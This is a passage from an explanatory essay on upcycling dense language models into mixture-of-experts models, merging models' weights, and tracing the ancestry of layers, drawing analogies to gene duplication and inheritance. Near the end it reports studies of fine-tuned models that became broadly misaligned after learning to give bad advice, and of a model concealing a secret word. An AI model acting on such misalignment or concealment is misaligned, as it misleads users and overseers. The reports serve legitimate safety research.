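where A, C and the α's are positive constants. A larger D₁ gives the upcycled model a lower starting loss, but it also shrinks the exponent on D₂, so the loss falls more slowly. They suggest that when a layer is already close to its best setting, its copies have less reason to move apart. In *Sparse Upcycling*, by contrast, the benefit was about the same however long the dense model had trained. That experiment used an image model and measured the advantage over continuing to train the dense model, so the two results may be compatible.

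### Making the copies different from the start

The simplest remedy is to add random noise to each copy. *Sparse Upcycling* reports that this did not work, as a little noise had no effect and a lot did harm. Nakamura and colleagues had more success adding noise to half of the weights in each expert, but partial re-initialization worked better. For this, they picked half of each expert's neurons at random, replaced all the weights of those neurons with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the old ones, and left the other neurons as exact copies.

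| How the experts started | Small model | Medium model |
|---|---|---|
| Random (whole model trained from scratch) | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise in half the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Copies with half the neurons replaced | 19.7 | 40.3 |
| Copies with all the neurons replaced | 18.9 | 38.9 |

The scores are averages over the 12 tasks. Replacing half of the neurons also changed what the experts did. With one common load-balancing method, the router in the model with exact copies chose the same two experts in every layer and hardly used the others. In the model with replaced neurons, some experts specialised in Japanese, English or computer code. But uneven use can't fully explain the lower scores, because a different balancing method spread the tokens more evenly among the exact copies without improving performance.

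Only half of the neurons in each of these experts descend from neurons in the dense model. The number of copies of each original neuron varies by chance. With eight experts, the average is four, but a neuron has a one in 256 chance of not being copied at all. In a layer with 14,336 neurons, like those in Llama 3 8B, about 56 would disappear.

*Marco-MoE* combines this method with smaller experts. It starts from Qwen3-0.6B, which has 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer. The developers cut each layer into eight slices for one model and four for another, then copied the slices to make 232 and 256 experts. If they copied every slice equally often, each has 29 descendants in the first model and 64 in the second. Slicing creates some variety without any random change, since two slices of a layer have no neurons in common. But when a layer is cut into N slices, the output would be about N times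 too small, because the dense layer adds up all the slices at full strength while the router's weights sum to one. To compensate, the developers multiplied each of the three matrices in a slice by the cube root of N, which made the loss less erratic during training. Their comparisons show that upcycling sped up training, but don't separate the effect of slicing from that of the random replacements.

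*SPRI* (Shan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the differences from the original weights. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. One "shared" expert is an exact copy of the dense layer and processes every token. Eight other experts copy the matrices U and G, but each receives a quarter of the components of D, shrunk to a thousandth of D's size. These eight therefore start as small, varied corrections to the shared expert.

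The researchers tested the method on speech translation from English into 15 languages, with far less training data than upcycling normally uses. In the results below, the change in output is the KL divergence from the dense model before further training, and BLEU measures how closely translations match human ones.

| Method | Change in output | Diversity of experts | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned dense model | 0 | – | 19.66 |
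| Exact copies | 1.64 | 0.01% | 17.19 |
| Copies with noise | 1.64 | 2% | 18.36 |
| Copies with some neurons replaced | 4.93 | 99.99% | 18.85 |
| SPRI | 0.12 | 88.02% | 22.24 |

More diverse experts generally did better, but replacing neurons produced the most diversity and still did worse than fine-tuning the dense model. Shan and colleagues conclude that when data is scarce, experts should differ without disturbing what the model already does. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, though, because all the upcycled models had a shared expert. With exact copies, the shared expert outputs E(x) and the other experts together add another E(x), so the layer starts out producing twice what the dense layer did. This doubling probably explains why exact copying changed the output at all, and it may account for some of the poor translations.

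The router can also make the experts more diverse. In *Router Upcycling*, Ran, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built routers from the weights of the dense model's attention heads instead of random numbers. The average benchmark score rose from 43.8 to 45.8, and the experts' outputs became less alike. In this design, an attention head passes its weights to an attention head in the new model and also contributes to a router, which directs tokens to experts.

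### Experts with two parents

Copies can also diverge before they enter the same model. In Branch-Train-MiX, developers copy the whole dense model, train each copy on a different kind of data, and then combine the copies' feed-forward layers as experts in one model. Nakamura and colleagues tried this with separate copies for Japanese, English and code. Their medium-sized model scored 38.6, better than exact copying but worse than replacing half of the neurons, even though it had 300 billion tokens of extra training.

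In *Upcycling Instruction Tuning from Dense to Mixture-of-Experts via Parameter Merging*, Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) obtained different experts with fewer resources. They fine-tuned one dense model and saved several checkpoints, because earlier and later ones did best on different tests. The feed-forward layers from these checkpoints became the first experts. To make more, they used a procedure based on genetic algorithms, which are searches modelled on evolution. It picks the two experts that differ most as "parents", discards some of their changes at random as mutation, and merges them in random proportions. Their model with eight experts per layer averaged 39.7 on nine benchmarks, against 38.6 for the better of two versions made from exact copies.

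Each new expert has two parents and inherits differences from both. Unlike most genetic algorithms, the procedure selects parents for their differences rather than their performance, so it has mutation and a kind of recombination but no selection for usefulness. Hui and colleagues also trained the router in advance to recognise what each expert was good at, so the new experts may not be the only reason for the higher score.

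### Copying experts again

Experts can also have descendants. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes a language model that grew in stages from a small dense model to 120 billion weights. The first mixture had eight layers with 20 experts each, and each expert started with a random half of the dense layer's neurons. To deepen the model to 20 layers, Shravan arranged copies of the original layers in the order 1–8, 1–4, 1–8, so the first four had three copies each and the last four had two. He then made 23 variants of every expert, or 460 per layer, and replaced half of the neurons in each variant at random. Each expert in the first four original layers therefore had 3 × 23 = 69 descendants, and each expert in the last four had 46.

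Near-identical copies were again a problem because the router tended to select only one expert from each family of 23, so the model behaved as if it still had about 20 experts per layer. Shravan addressed this by choosing experts partly at random for a while so that the unused ones could learn. The collapse was clearest in a trial whose copies were more alike than those in the released model.

Some experts in a layer can be copied more times than others. Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Upcycling*, enlarged models that already had experts, for example from 32 to 64 per layer. In one version, they used gradients to estimate how much each expert mattered to the model's performance, and made more copies of those that mattered most. Every expert kept at least one copy, and the total was fixed in advance. With little further training, unequal copying closed more than three times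 as much of the gap with a full-size model trained from scratch as equal copying did.

### The comparison with gene duplication

Genes also duplicate within a genome, when a copying error gives an organism two copies of a gene where its parents had one. One copy can then change while the other keeps doing the original job. Most duplicates eventually lose their function through mutation. Others survive because one copy acquires a new function, or because the two divide the old functions between them. Humans can tell red from green because a gene for a light-sensitive protein duplicated in an ancestor of monkeys and apes, and the proteins made from the two copies came to respond to different wavelengths.

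Similar things happen to upcycled experts. Some divide the original layer's work, as when one specialises in Japanese and another in code, while others go almost unused. In both cases, because the copies are redundant, one can change without the original function being lost.

An expert that receives no tokens gets no gradient from the prediction loss, so it may stay closer to the weights it was copied from than experts that process many tokens. An unused gene, by contrast, decays because mutations keep accumulating in it. Mutations are also undirected, unlike gradient descent updates.

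A more important difference is that a duplicated gene has to spread through a population. It arises in one individual, and for many generations some members of the species have two copies while others have one. The duplicate may become common or vanish, and further copying errors can raise or lower the number of copies again. In upcycling, all the copies are in one model, and engineers decide how many there are. The experts compete for tokens, and those that receive more tokens get more training. Training can make an expert more or less influential, but it can't add or delete copies.

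### Applying the four tests

Upcycled experts easily pass the test of descent unless an engineer has replaced all of their neurons. If only half of an expert's neurons have been replaced with random ones, the expert descends only partly from the original layer, and tracing its neurons individually is more precise.

Resemblance ranges from almost complete, in the experts that Huang and colleagues measured, to fairly weak. Close resemblance tends to make the copies less useful, since nearly identical copies add little to the model.

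Exact copies of a single layer start with no differences to inherit, but once training has made them different, a second round of copying can pass those differences on. This happened in the models that Dwivedi and colleagues enlarged, where each new expert started with everything its source had learned. Testing whether the differences last would require comparing the families again after further training. In Shravan's model, the router tended to choose one expert per family, which suggests that the families remained distinct for a time. However, he had copied the router's weights along with the experts, so the router may have caused the pattern.

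Upcycling is the clearest case so far of parts of one model being copied different numbers of times, because each chosen feed-forward layer leaves several descendants and each attention layer leaves only one. Most recipes copy every chosen layer equally often, but in Dwivedi and colleagues' method the number of copies depends on an expert's estimated value to the model that currently contains it. This brings the process closer to selection, although all the copies are still kept or discarded together with that model.

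## Does merging recombine the parts of models or average them out?

Upcycling typically makes several descendants of one layer, while merging usually combines the corresponding layers of two or more models into one, often with no further training. Some merging methods copy a part unchanged from one parent, much as an animal gets each copy of a gene from either its mother or its father. Others average the parents' versions into a part that neither parent had. Averaging reduces the variation that natural selection needs.

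### How developers combine weights

The simplest method averages every weight. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the formula for N models with weights θ₁ to θ_N:

θ = (1/N) Σᵢ θᵢ

Many other methods start from the differences between fine-tuned models and their common base. If the base has weights θ₀, the "task vector" of model i is τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors to the base:

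θ = θ₀ + λ Σᵢ τᵢ

With two models and λ = 0.5, this is the same as averaging them. With λ = 1, the merged model gets both sets of changes at full strength.

Changes from different models can cancel out. Suppose three models changed the same weight by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.4. The average is +0.2, a smaller change than any of the three. TIES discards each model's smallest changes, then compares the totals of the positive and negative changes to each weight. Here the positive total is larger, so TIES averages only the two positive changes and gets +0.5. DARE, which Aloe's developers combined with TIES, discards changes at random and enlarges the rest, multiplying them by ten if it discards 90 per cent.

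These methods apply one rule to the whole model, but developers can also treat parts differently. *Weight Patching* (2026) estimates how much each attention head and neuron contributes to an expert model's skill, and uses the estimates to set a separate mixing ratio for each one. Layer stacking copies whole layers from different models without mixing their weights. For example, a developer might put layers 1 to 20 of one model below layers 15 to 32 of another to make a 38-layer model.

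### Why merging usually needs a common ancestor

Averaging can fail even when two networks compute exactly the same thing. Let relu be the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. A network with two hidden neurons can then output its own input, because

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

In network A, the first neuron computes relu(x) and the second computes relu(−x). Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order:

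| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| Network B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Two perfect networks, A and B, can differ only in the order of their neurons and still have an average that outputs 0 for every input. If the developer swaps B's neurons to match A's before averaging, the networks become identical, so their average is also perfect.

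Attention heads have a similar weakness. A head computes how strongly one token affects another by multiplying query and key values, so making all the query weights nine times as large and the key weights a ninth as large doesn't change its output. But averaging this rescaled head with the original multiplies the queries by 5 and the keys by 5/9, which makes the attention scores about 2.8 times too large. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) derives this result and proposes merging the product of the query and key matrices instead.

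Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly avoid these problems, since their neurons and heads start in the same order and at the same scale. But sharing a base doesn't guarantee that models will merge well. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image models fine-tuned for 2,048 steps reached 90.0 per cent accuracy, against 88.4 per cent for those fine-tuned for 256 steps. Yet under task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, merges of the 256-step models were about three percentage points more accurate than merges of the 2,048-step models. This suggests that models' parts may become less compatible as the models train apart for longer.

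### Realigning unrelated models

Researchers test whether two models can be averaged by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss L along the way exceeds what the two endpoints would lead us to expect:

max over λ of L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)]

If the barrier is close to zero, the models have linear mode connectivity. In the two-neuron example, the barrier is high before the swap and zero after it.

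Real networks have far too many possible neuron orderings to try them all. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons. Its fastest method searches for the ordering that makes one model's weights most similar to the other's. The method finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, and repeats this across layers until nothing improves, which takes from seconds to a few minutes. With such methods, the researchers merged two independently trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, with no loss barrier. They also constructed networks that no reordering could connect without a barrier, so the success depends on the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to find.

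Reordering is not enough to align transformers, because rotating or rescaling their internal signals can also leave the output unchanged. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used these other symmetries in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* to find the first low-barrier paths between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. Li and Shen (2026) extended the approach to larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. For two versions of Pythia-1B, the barrier was 4.60 without realignment and 4.75 after matching similar weights. It fell to 0.23 when they used gradient descent to find transformations of both models that kept each model's own outputs the same but improved the models in between. A barrier of 4.60 multiplies perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by about 100,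 while a barrier of 0.23 raises it by about a quarter. The barrier for OLMo-7B stayed much higher.

Realignment pairs neurons by similarity, so when a developer averages a pair from separately trained models, the new neuron has two parents with no common ancestor. A low barrier shows only that the merged model performs about as well as its parents, not that it has inherited different abilities from each.

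Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that very wide networks can sometimes be averaged without realignment. They used image classifiers 16 or 32 times the usual width. Averaging the weights of two such networks equally gave almost the same answers as running both and averaging their outputs. This can happen if each network's activity lies in directions that the other's weights ignore, a condition they call reciprocal orthogonality. In a toy example, network A computes relu(x) with its first neuron, and network B computes relu(−x) with its second. All their other weights are zero, so adding the two networks' weights leaves both neurons unchanged.

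In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) reordered neurons to produce this separation in narrower networks, then added the weights instead of averaging them. They combined a classifier of handwritten digits with a classifier of clothing, a case in which matching similar weights works poorly. A merged network can therefore keep both parents' computations even if few of its weights equal those of either parent.

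### Blending and particulate inheritance

Biologists once faced a similar question about heredity. Charles Darwin, like most of his contemporaries, accepted "blending" inheritance, in which offspring are intermediate between their parents. In 1867, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected that blending would swamp any useful new variant. A change in one individual would be half as large in its offspring, a quarter as large in the next generation and soon negligible. More generally, blending with random mating halves the genetic variance in every generation, as Charlesworth and Edwards (2018) state in *A century of variance*.

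The same calculation applies to a weight that varies across a population of models. If two independent parents have values a and b, each with variance V, the variance of their average is

Var((a + b)/2) = (V + V)/4 = V/2

Another round of averaging leaves V/4, and ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of V. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas pointed to "particulate" inheritance, in which parents pass on genes intact. If a child takes either a or b with equal probability, its value has the same distribution as its parents' values, so the variance stays at V. In a small population, some variants will still disappear by chance.

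For example, suppose half the models in a large population have a weight of 0 and half have a weight of 1, so the variance is 0.25. After random pairs are averaged, a quarter of the offspring have 0, half have 0.5 and a quarter have 1, so the variance falls to 0.125. If each child instead copies one parent, the population still has equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

The main merging methods fall at different points between blending and particulate inheritance:

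| Method | What a merged weight contains | Variance left by two independent parents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal averaging | The mean of both values | V/2 |
| Averaging in a ratio of 90 to 10 | Mostly one parent's value | 0.82V |
| Task arithmetic | The base value plus λ times both changes | 2λ²V |
| TIES | One parent's change, the mean of both, or neither | Depends on what it discards |
| DARE | A random selection of changes, enlarged | Depends on what it discards |
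| Layer stacking | One parent's value, with the rest of its layer | V |

For task arithmetic, V is the variance of the changes to a common base. If λ = 1, the variance doubles, but inheritance is still not particulate because each merged weight contains the sum of both changes and no later merge could separate them.

TIES and DARE are closer to particulate inheritance, but their particles are single weights. When two parents' changes to a weight conflict, TIES keeps one and drops the other. If DARE discards 90 per cent of each parent's changes, 18 per cent of weights get a change from exactly one parent, 1 per cent get changes from both and 81 per cent stay at the base value. A neuron in Llama 3 8B has 12,288 weights, so hardly any neuron would receive all its changes from one parent. Similarly, if a genome broke up between almost every pair of DNA letters, no gene would stay intact for selection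 to favour. In layer stacking, the particles are whole layers, so a useful combination of weights within one layer survives if the developer chooses that layer.

### Evolutionary merging

Merging many layers requires choosing many ratios, and Sakana AI (2024), a company in Tokyo, used an evolutionary algorithm to choose them. The algorithm can vary how much each parent contributes to each layer, which of the parents' layers the new model stacks, or both. In one experiment, the company combined a Japanese language model, Shisa-Gamma, with two English models specialised in mathematics, WizardMath and Abel. The algorithm tested each merged model on Japanese maths problems and used the best settings to generate new ones. After 100 to 150 generations, the final model did much better on a separate set of problems than any of the three originals.

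Sakana AI's later method, CycleQD, keeps a varied population of models instead of searching for a single best one. *Population-based Model Merging via Quality Diversity* describes a grid whose cells represent different combinations of skills, such as strong coding with weak database work. The skills take turns as the measure of quality, and a new model replaces the one in its cell only if it scores higher on the current measure. The method merges two models to make each child, then mutates the child by adjusting the main components of its weight changes. In one experiment, it evolved versions of Llama 3 8B for coding, database work and operating-system tasks.

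The search can also evolve separate ratios for different kinds of parts. In *Darwin Family*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a merge with 14 numbers, including separate ratios for attention and feed-forward layers and for six blocks of the network. Their main model scored 86.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 86.2 per cent for its better parent and 86.1 per cent for a simple merge. The test has 198 questions, so the gain over the better parent is between one and two questions. The searches tended to preserve attention layers and mix feed-forward layers more. But the final ratio also depended on a separate measure of each matrix's importance, so selection may not be the only cause of this pattern.

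### How M2N2 works

These methods need developers to decide in advance where one part ends and another begins. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, removed this requirement with M2N2, short for Model Merging of Natural Niches. It treats a model's weights as one long list and picks a random split point s and a mixing ratio m for each merge. With parents A and B, the child is

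child = [mix(A, B; m) before s, mix(A, B; 1 − m) from s onwards]

where m is B's share. If m is 0.2, the first segment is mostly from A and the second mostly from B. If m is 0, the child takes each segment whole from one parent, as in particulate inheritance. At 0.5, the split point makes no difference and the merge is pure blending. The mixing follows an arc instead of a straight line, a method called SLERP that is almost the same as averaging when the parents are very similar.

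The computer keeps an archive of models and adds each child that outperforms the archive's worst member. Each merge has a new split point, which can fall anywhere, including in the middle of a layer. Because children can then become parents, later models can contain many segments from different ancestors.

To keep the archive varied, M2N2 makes models compete for the points available on each training example. Let s_j(A) be model A's score on example j, z_j the total score of all models in the archive on it, and c_j the number of points available. Apart from a tiny number that prevents division by zero, A's fitness is

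F(A) = Σ_j c_j s_j(A)/z_j

If ten models solve an easy problem worth one point, each gets 0.1 points. A model that alone solves a hard problem gets the full point, so it scores higher than a model that solves nine such easy problems and gets 0.9. An ordinary accuracy score would rank the second model higher.

M2N2 chooses the first parent according to its fitness and the second with an "attraction score":

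g(A, B) = Σ_j (c_j/z_j) max(s_j(B) − s_j(A), 0)

Model B's attraction score for model A is high if B does well where A does badly, especially on examples that few other models solve. A copy of A would score zero. Choosing parents with complementary strengths also helps keep the population from becoming uniform under repeated merging.

### What the M2N2 experiments found

Abrantes and colleagues first evolved small networks, with 19,210 weights each, to recognise handwritten digits. With random starting weights and random mutations, M2N2 outperformed the other merging methods. It performed about as well as CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm that adjusted the weights directly, but ten runs took about one hour, compared with 15 hours for CMA-ES. An ordinary genetic algorithm improved faster early on with merging than without it, but then got stuck at a worse result because its models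 became too similar. The split point made little difference here, but it was crucial when they started from two trained networks, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9, and used no mutation.

The second experiment merged two language models built on the Llama 2 7B design, one specialised in maths and the other in acting as an agent, for example when shopping on a website. Each method had 1,000 evaluations. The scores are averages over three runs:

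| Model or method | Maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath 7B | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol 7B | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| CMA-ES with one ratio per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| M2N2 without the split point | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

The model merged with M2N2 kept nearly all of one parent's shopping ability but lost almost half of the other's maths ability. Abrantes and colleagues describe both the split point and attraction as crucial. But attraction added only about half a point, which is less than the variation between runs. The evidence for the split point is somewhat better.

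In the third experiment, Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators derived from SDXL, one of them trained on Japanese captions. The result scored 13.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 18.2 for the Japanese model and 13.5 for a merge by CMA-ES. The merged model also handled English captions well, although the search used only Japanese captions. The researchers took the entire caption-processing component from the Japanese model. They merged the attention layers separately from the rest, a division they compare to that of DNA into chromosomes.

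All these experiments score only the whole merged model, whereas some experiments that breed network fragments directly score each fragment. A harmful segment can therefore spread if it is next to a very useful one. Selection also acts on genes through whole organisms, but recombination, which ordinary gradient descent lacks, puts each gene in many combinations, so a gene that helps in most of them can become more common. Similarly, in M2N2, a segment that improved most of the children containing it could become more common in the archive. Abrantes and colleagues did not trace individual segments, so their results don't show whether this happened.

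They also suggest that models evolving together would remain compatible, because a model that diverged too far could no longer produce good offspring. Separate "species" might then form, whose members could merge with each other but not with members of other species. They have not tested this.

### Do circuits and features survive?

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, looked for the parents' attention heads in merged models. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to classify how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale, and another to refuse harmful requests. Then they merged the two in equal proportions by averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE-TIES. The merged models refused 81 to 85 per cent of attacks, close to the refusal model's 88 per cent. But their classification accuracy was at most 12.9 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the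 classification model and 25 per cent for random guessing.

The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so they did not simply cancel out. But the refusal model's changes were four to five times as large as the other model's, and TIES chose their sign in 73.5 per cent of the cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers trained the refusal model on less data, its large changes became much rarer and DARE-TIES favoured classification instead. Even then, the merged model classified only 20 per cent of prompts correctly.

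To find which heads each model needed, the researchers disabled as many as possible while keeping its performance within three points of normal. The classifier needed 76 of its 104 heads. Between 49 and 65 per cent of these were still necessary after merging, and the researchers conclude that a structure can survive without its function. The loss of function is much clearer than the survival of the structure, which is doubtful. After averaging, for instance, the merged model needed 42 of the classifier's 76 heads, or 55 per cent, but it needed 62 per cent of all heads, including eight of the 11 that neither parent had needed. The classifier's heads were therefore no more likely than others to remain necessary.

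A merged model can lose much of one parent's ability even if it contains all of that parent's changes at full strength, because changes inherited from other parents can interfere. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) started with a model that recognised house numbers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and added the task vectors of models trained for other tasks. Accuracy fell to 41.0 per cent. When the researchers first adapted the other task vectors to have less effect outside their own tasks, accuracy fell only to 94.9 per cent.

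Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied traits that appear during fine-tuning although nobody trained for them. They used two models that had learned to give bad advice, one on medicine and one on finance. Both had also become broadly misaligned, like Cloud and colleagues' teacher that learned from insecure code. Merging the two preserved 83 to 96 per cent of the broad misalignment, but merging one of them equally with a harmless model preserved about 1 per cent or less. Simple dilution would have preserved half, so a trait can vanish much faster than the weight changes that cause it. The narrower habit of giving bad medical advice faded more slowly. When the harmless model's share was 40 per cent, one merge kept 37 per cent of the narrow habit but only 10 per cent of the broad misalignment.

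Merging also failed to create an ability that depended on joint training. Zhou and Rodolà studied models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. In 23.7 per cent of cases, a model trained on two tasks together identified a secret word that the other model was concealing. Models trained on either task alone did so in at most 9.5 per cent of cases, and merges of those models in at most 12.6 per cent. No weighted sum of the two task vectors could reproduce more than 37 per cent of the jointly trained model's changes, measured by squared length. These experiments merged low-rank adapters, so the results may not apply to merges of all the weights.

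### What a merged part inherits

Merged parts pass the test of descent, but a stacked layer has one parent, while an averaged layer has as many as there are models in the merge. If a developer averages ten models equally, each contributes a tenth of every weight, so it makes little sense to call any one of the ten layers the ancestor. If the developer also realigns the neurons, a neuron's position no longer identifies its ancestors unless the developer records the reordering.

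Resemblance between models is easy to find but may be weak evidence of inheritance. Every layer of the merged safety models was almost identical in direction to the base model, with a cosine similarity above 0.9998, but the merged models could not classify prompts. Comparing a part's changes from the base, or what the part does, is a better way to tell whether it inherited something from a particular parent.

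The methods differ most in how much inherited variation they preserve. Stacked layers pass on all their differences, while averaging halves the variance each time. A population of models merged only by averaging would soon become uniform unless developers kept fine-tuning them to add new differences. M2N2 can preserve variation or average it out, depending on the mixing ratio.

Averaging fails the test of separate copy number because every part of a parent contributes once to the new model, in the same proportion. Stacking can pass it because a developer may leave out one layer of a parent and include another twice. When the mixing ratio is uneven, M2N2 also passes on different segments of a parent in different proportions, although "copies" are hard to count if a segment is 80 per cent one parent and 20 per cent the other. In *Weight Patching*, each head's share depends on its own estimated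 contribution to a skill. This is closer to selection on parts than a score for the whole model is, but it is calculated for a single merge, and selection would require the useful heads to keep gaining descendants over several generations.

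## How can the ancestry of a part be traced?

Developers often leave no reliable record of where a model's parts came from. Hugging Face lets them name a model's parent but neither requires nor checks this. More than 60 per cent of the models there name none, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Without a record, the evidence has to come from the models themselves. If two models have similar layers, one layer may descend from the other, both may descend from a third, or similar training may have produced them separately.

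### Homology and convergence

Biologists call a similarity homologous if organisms inherited it from a common ancestor, and convergent if it evolved separately. Human arms and bat wings have corresponding bones because both inherited them from an early four-limbed animal. Humans and octopuses both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image, but they evolved these eyes separately, since their last common ancestor lacked them. A feature can also be homologous in one respect and convergent in another. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings, because the ancestors of birds and bats evolved flight separately. Similarly, if two developers fine-tune the same model on arithmetic, the corresponding attention heads in the two resulting models are homologous, but any new function that both heads acquired during fine-tuning is convergent.

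Useful features are relatively poor evidence of common descent, since selection can produce them more than once. Useless features are often better evidence. Humans and chimpanzees can't make vitamin C because both inherited a broken copy of the same gene, with many of the same defects. Guinea pigs can't make it either, but their copy broke separately and in different places. The specific defects are therefore better evidence of relatedness than the loss itself, which is convergent between humans and guinea pigs.

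### Similar parts in unrelated networks

Networks that share no ancestor develop some similar parts. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) looks for neurons that respond to the same inputs in models with different random starting weights. Only 1 to 5 per cent of GPT-2's neurons are universal in this sense, according to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). That may understate how much the models have in common, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things and one concept can involve many neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to the crosscoder, break a model's activity down into features. Researchers who compare these features have found much more similarity, even between models of different sizes and designs.

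Larger structures can also recur. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models trained from different random starts, and maps how sensitive their components are to different kinds of token. The maps had very similar overall shapes but differed in some details that the researchers did not explain. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) treats universal neurons as evidence that models consistently learn some of the same circuits in separate training runs. But models trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, can develop quite different circuits when their random starts differ.

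A shared feature or circuit is weak evidence of common descent, particularly if it is useful for predicting text. Stronger evidence would be a shared detail that makes no difference to performance, like the broken vitamin C gene.

### The order of the neurons

The order of the neurons in a feed-forward layer is such a detail, since shuffling them leaves the output unchanged. Two separately trained layers might develop some similar neurons, but there is no reason for them to be in the same positions. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) bases a statistical test on this.

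They pair each neuron in one model's layer with a neuron in the other's, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity of their weights as high as possible. They then calculate how well the positions agree:

r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of neurons and dᵢ is the difference in position between the two neurons in pair i. If a layer has four neurons and the pairing swaps only the last two, the squared differences add up to 2 and r is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical order gives 1, and unrelated layers give 0 on average.

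From r they calculate a p-value, the probability of getting agreement at least this good if the models were unrelated. Random starting weights have no preferred order, and the usual training methods treat every position alike, so in unrelated models every ordering is equally likely. With only ten neurons, the chance of a perfect match is one in 3.6 million. The calculation doesn't depend on what data either model learned from, which matters because shared data is the most obvious cause of convergence.

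Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B. They correctly identified the 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary software to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights. After 18 billion tokens the p-value was 0.82, so learning from the same text had not brought the neurons into the same order.

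Shuffling a copy's neurons hides it from this test without changing the model's behaviour. However, a neuron works only if its rows of U and G stay together, so a shuffle has to move both. In a second test, Zhu and colleagues pair the two models' neurons once by their Ux values and again by their Gx values, and check whether the two pairings agree. If the models are related, the pairings should agree even after a shuffle. There is no proof that this version gives exact probabilities, but its results for 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be.

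### Finding the source of a single layer

The second test also works on individual layers. Meta had said that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing some of its parts and training what remained. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the larger model's 32 layers with each of the smaller one's 28, and counted a pair as a match if the test's result was below 0.0001. Chance would produce about 0.09 such matches in 896 comparisons. They identified which layer each of the smaller model's layers probably came from. In the first feed-forward layer, the 8,192 surviving neurons came from all over the original 14,336, so 57 per cent of that layer's original neurons have a descendant in the smaller model. At least four of the larger model's layers have none.

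*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) uses a different detail that doesn't affect a model's output, the orientation of the lists of numbers inside it. Rotating every list in a transformer the same way, and adjusting the weights to match, would leave the output unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't change in the direction of such a rotation, so gradient descent doesn't push the weights that way, and a model tends to keep the orientation set by its random starting weights. This holds exactly for some training methods but only roughly for Adam, the most common one.

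The method first compares the two models' embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of n numbers. It finds the rotation that best lines them up, then the reordering of the n positions that is closest to this rotation. A score c measures how close it is. A perfect match scores n, while for unrelated models any particular reordering would usually score within a few units of zero. Since there are n! possible reorderings, the p-value is at most about

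n! × exp(−c²/2)

For n = 896 and c = 326, this is roughly 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁰, which is small enough to rule out coincidence. But we can't tell from it which model came first or whether both descend from a third. Zhang and Goldstein accept that their method can't yet reconstruct a family tree, and Zhu and colleagues also have difficulty telling a parent from a sibling.

Zhang and Goldstein also trained four small models from two random initializations on two datasets. Only models with the same initialization matched, regardless of dataset. Zhang and Goldstein count such models as homologous, which is reasonable, but it means that two layers can share an ancestor that is only a set of random weights. A match therefore shows common descent, but not that either layer inherited anything an earlier model had learned.

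The same method recovered the layer arrangement of SOLAR-10.7B from the attention layers' value matrices. SOLAR's developers had stacked the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B below the last 24, so Mistral's middle 16 layers appear twice in SOLAR.

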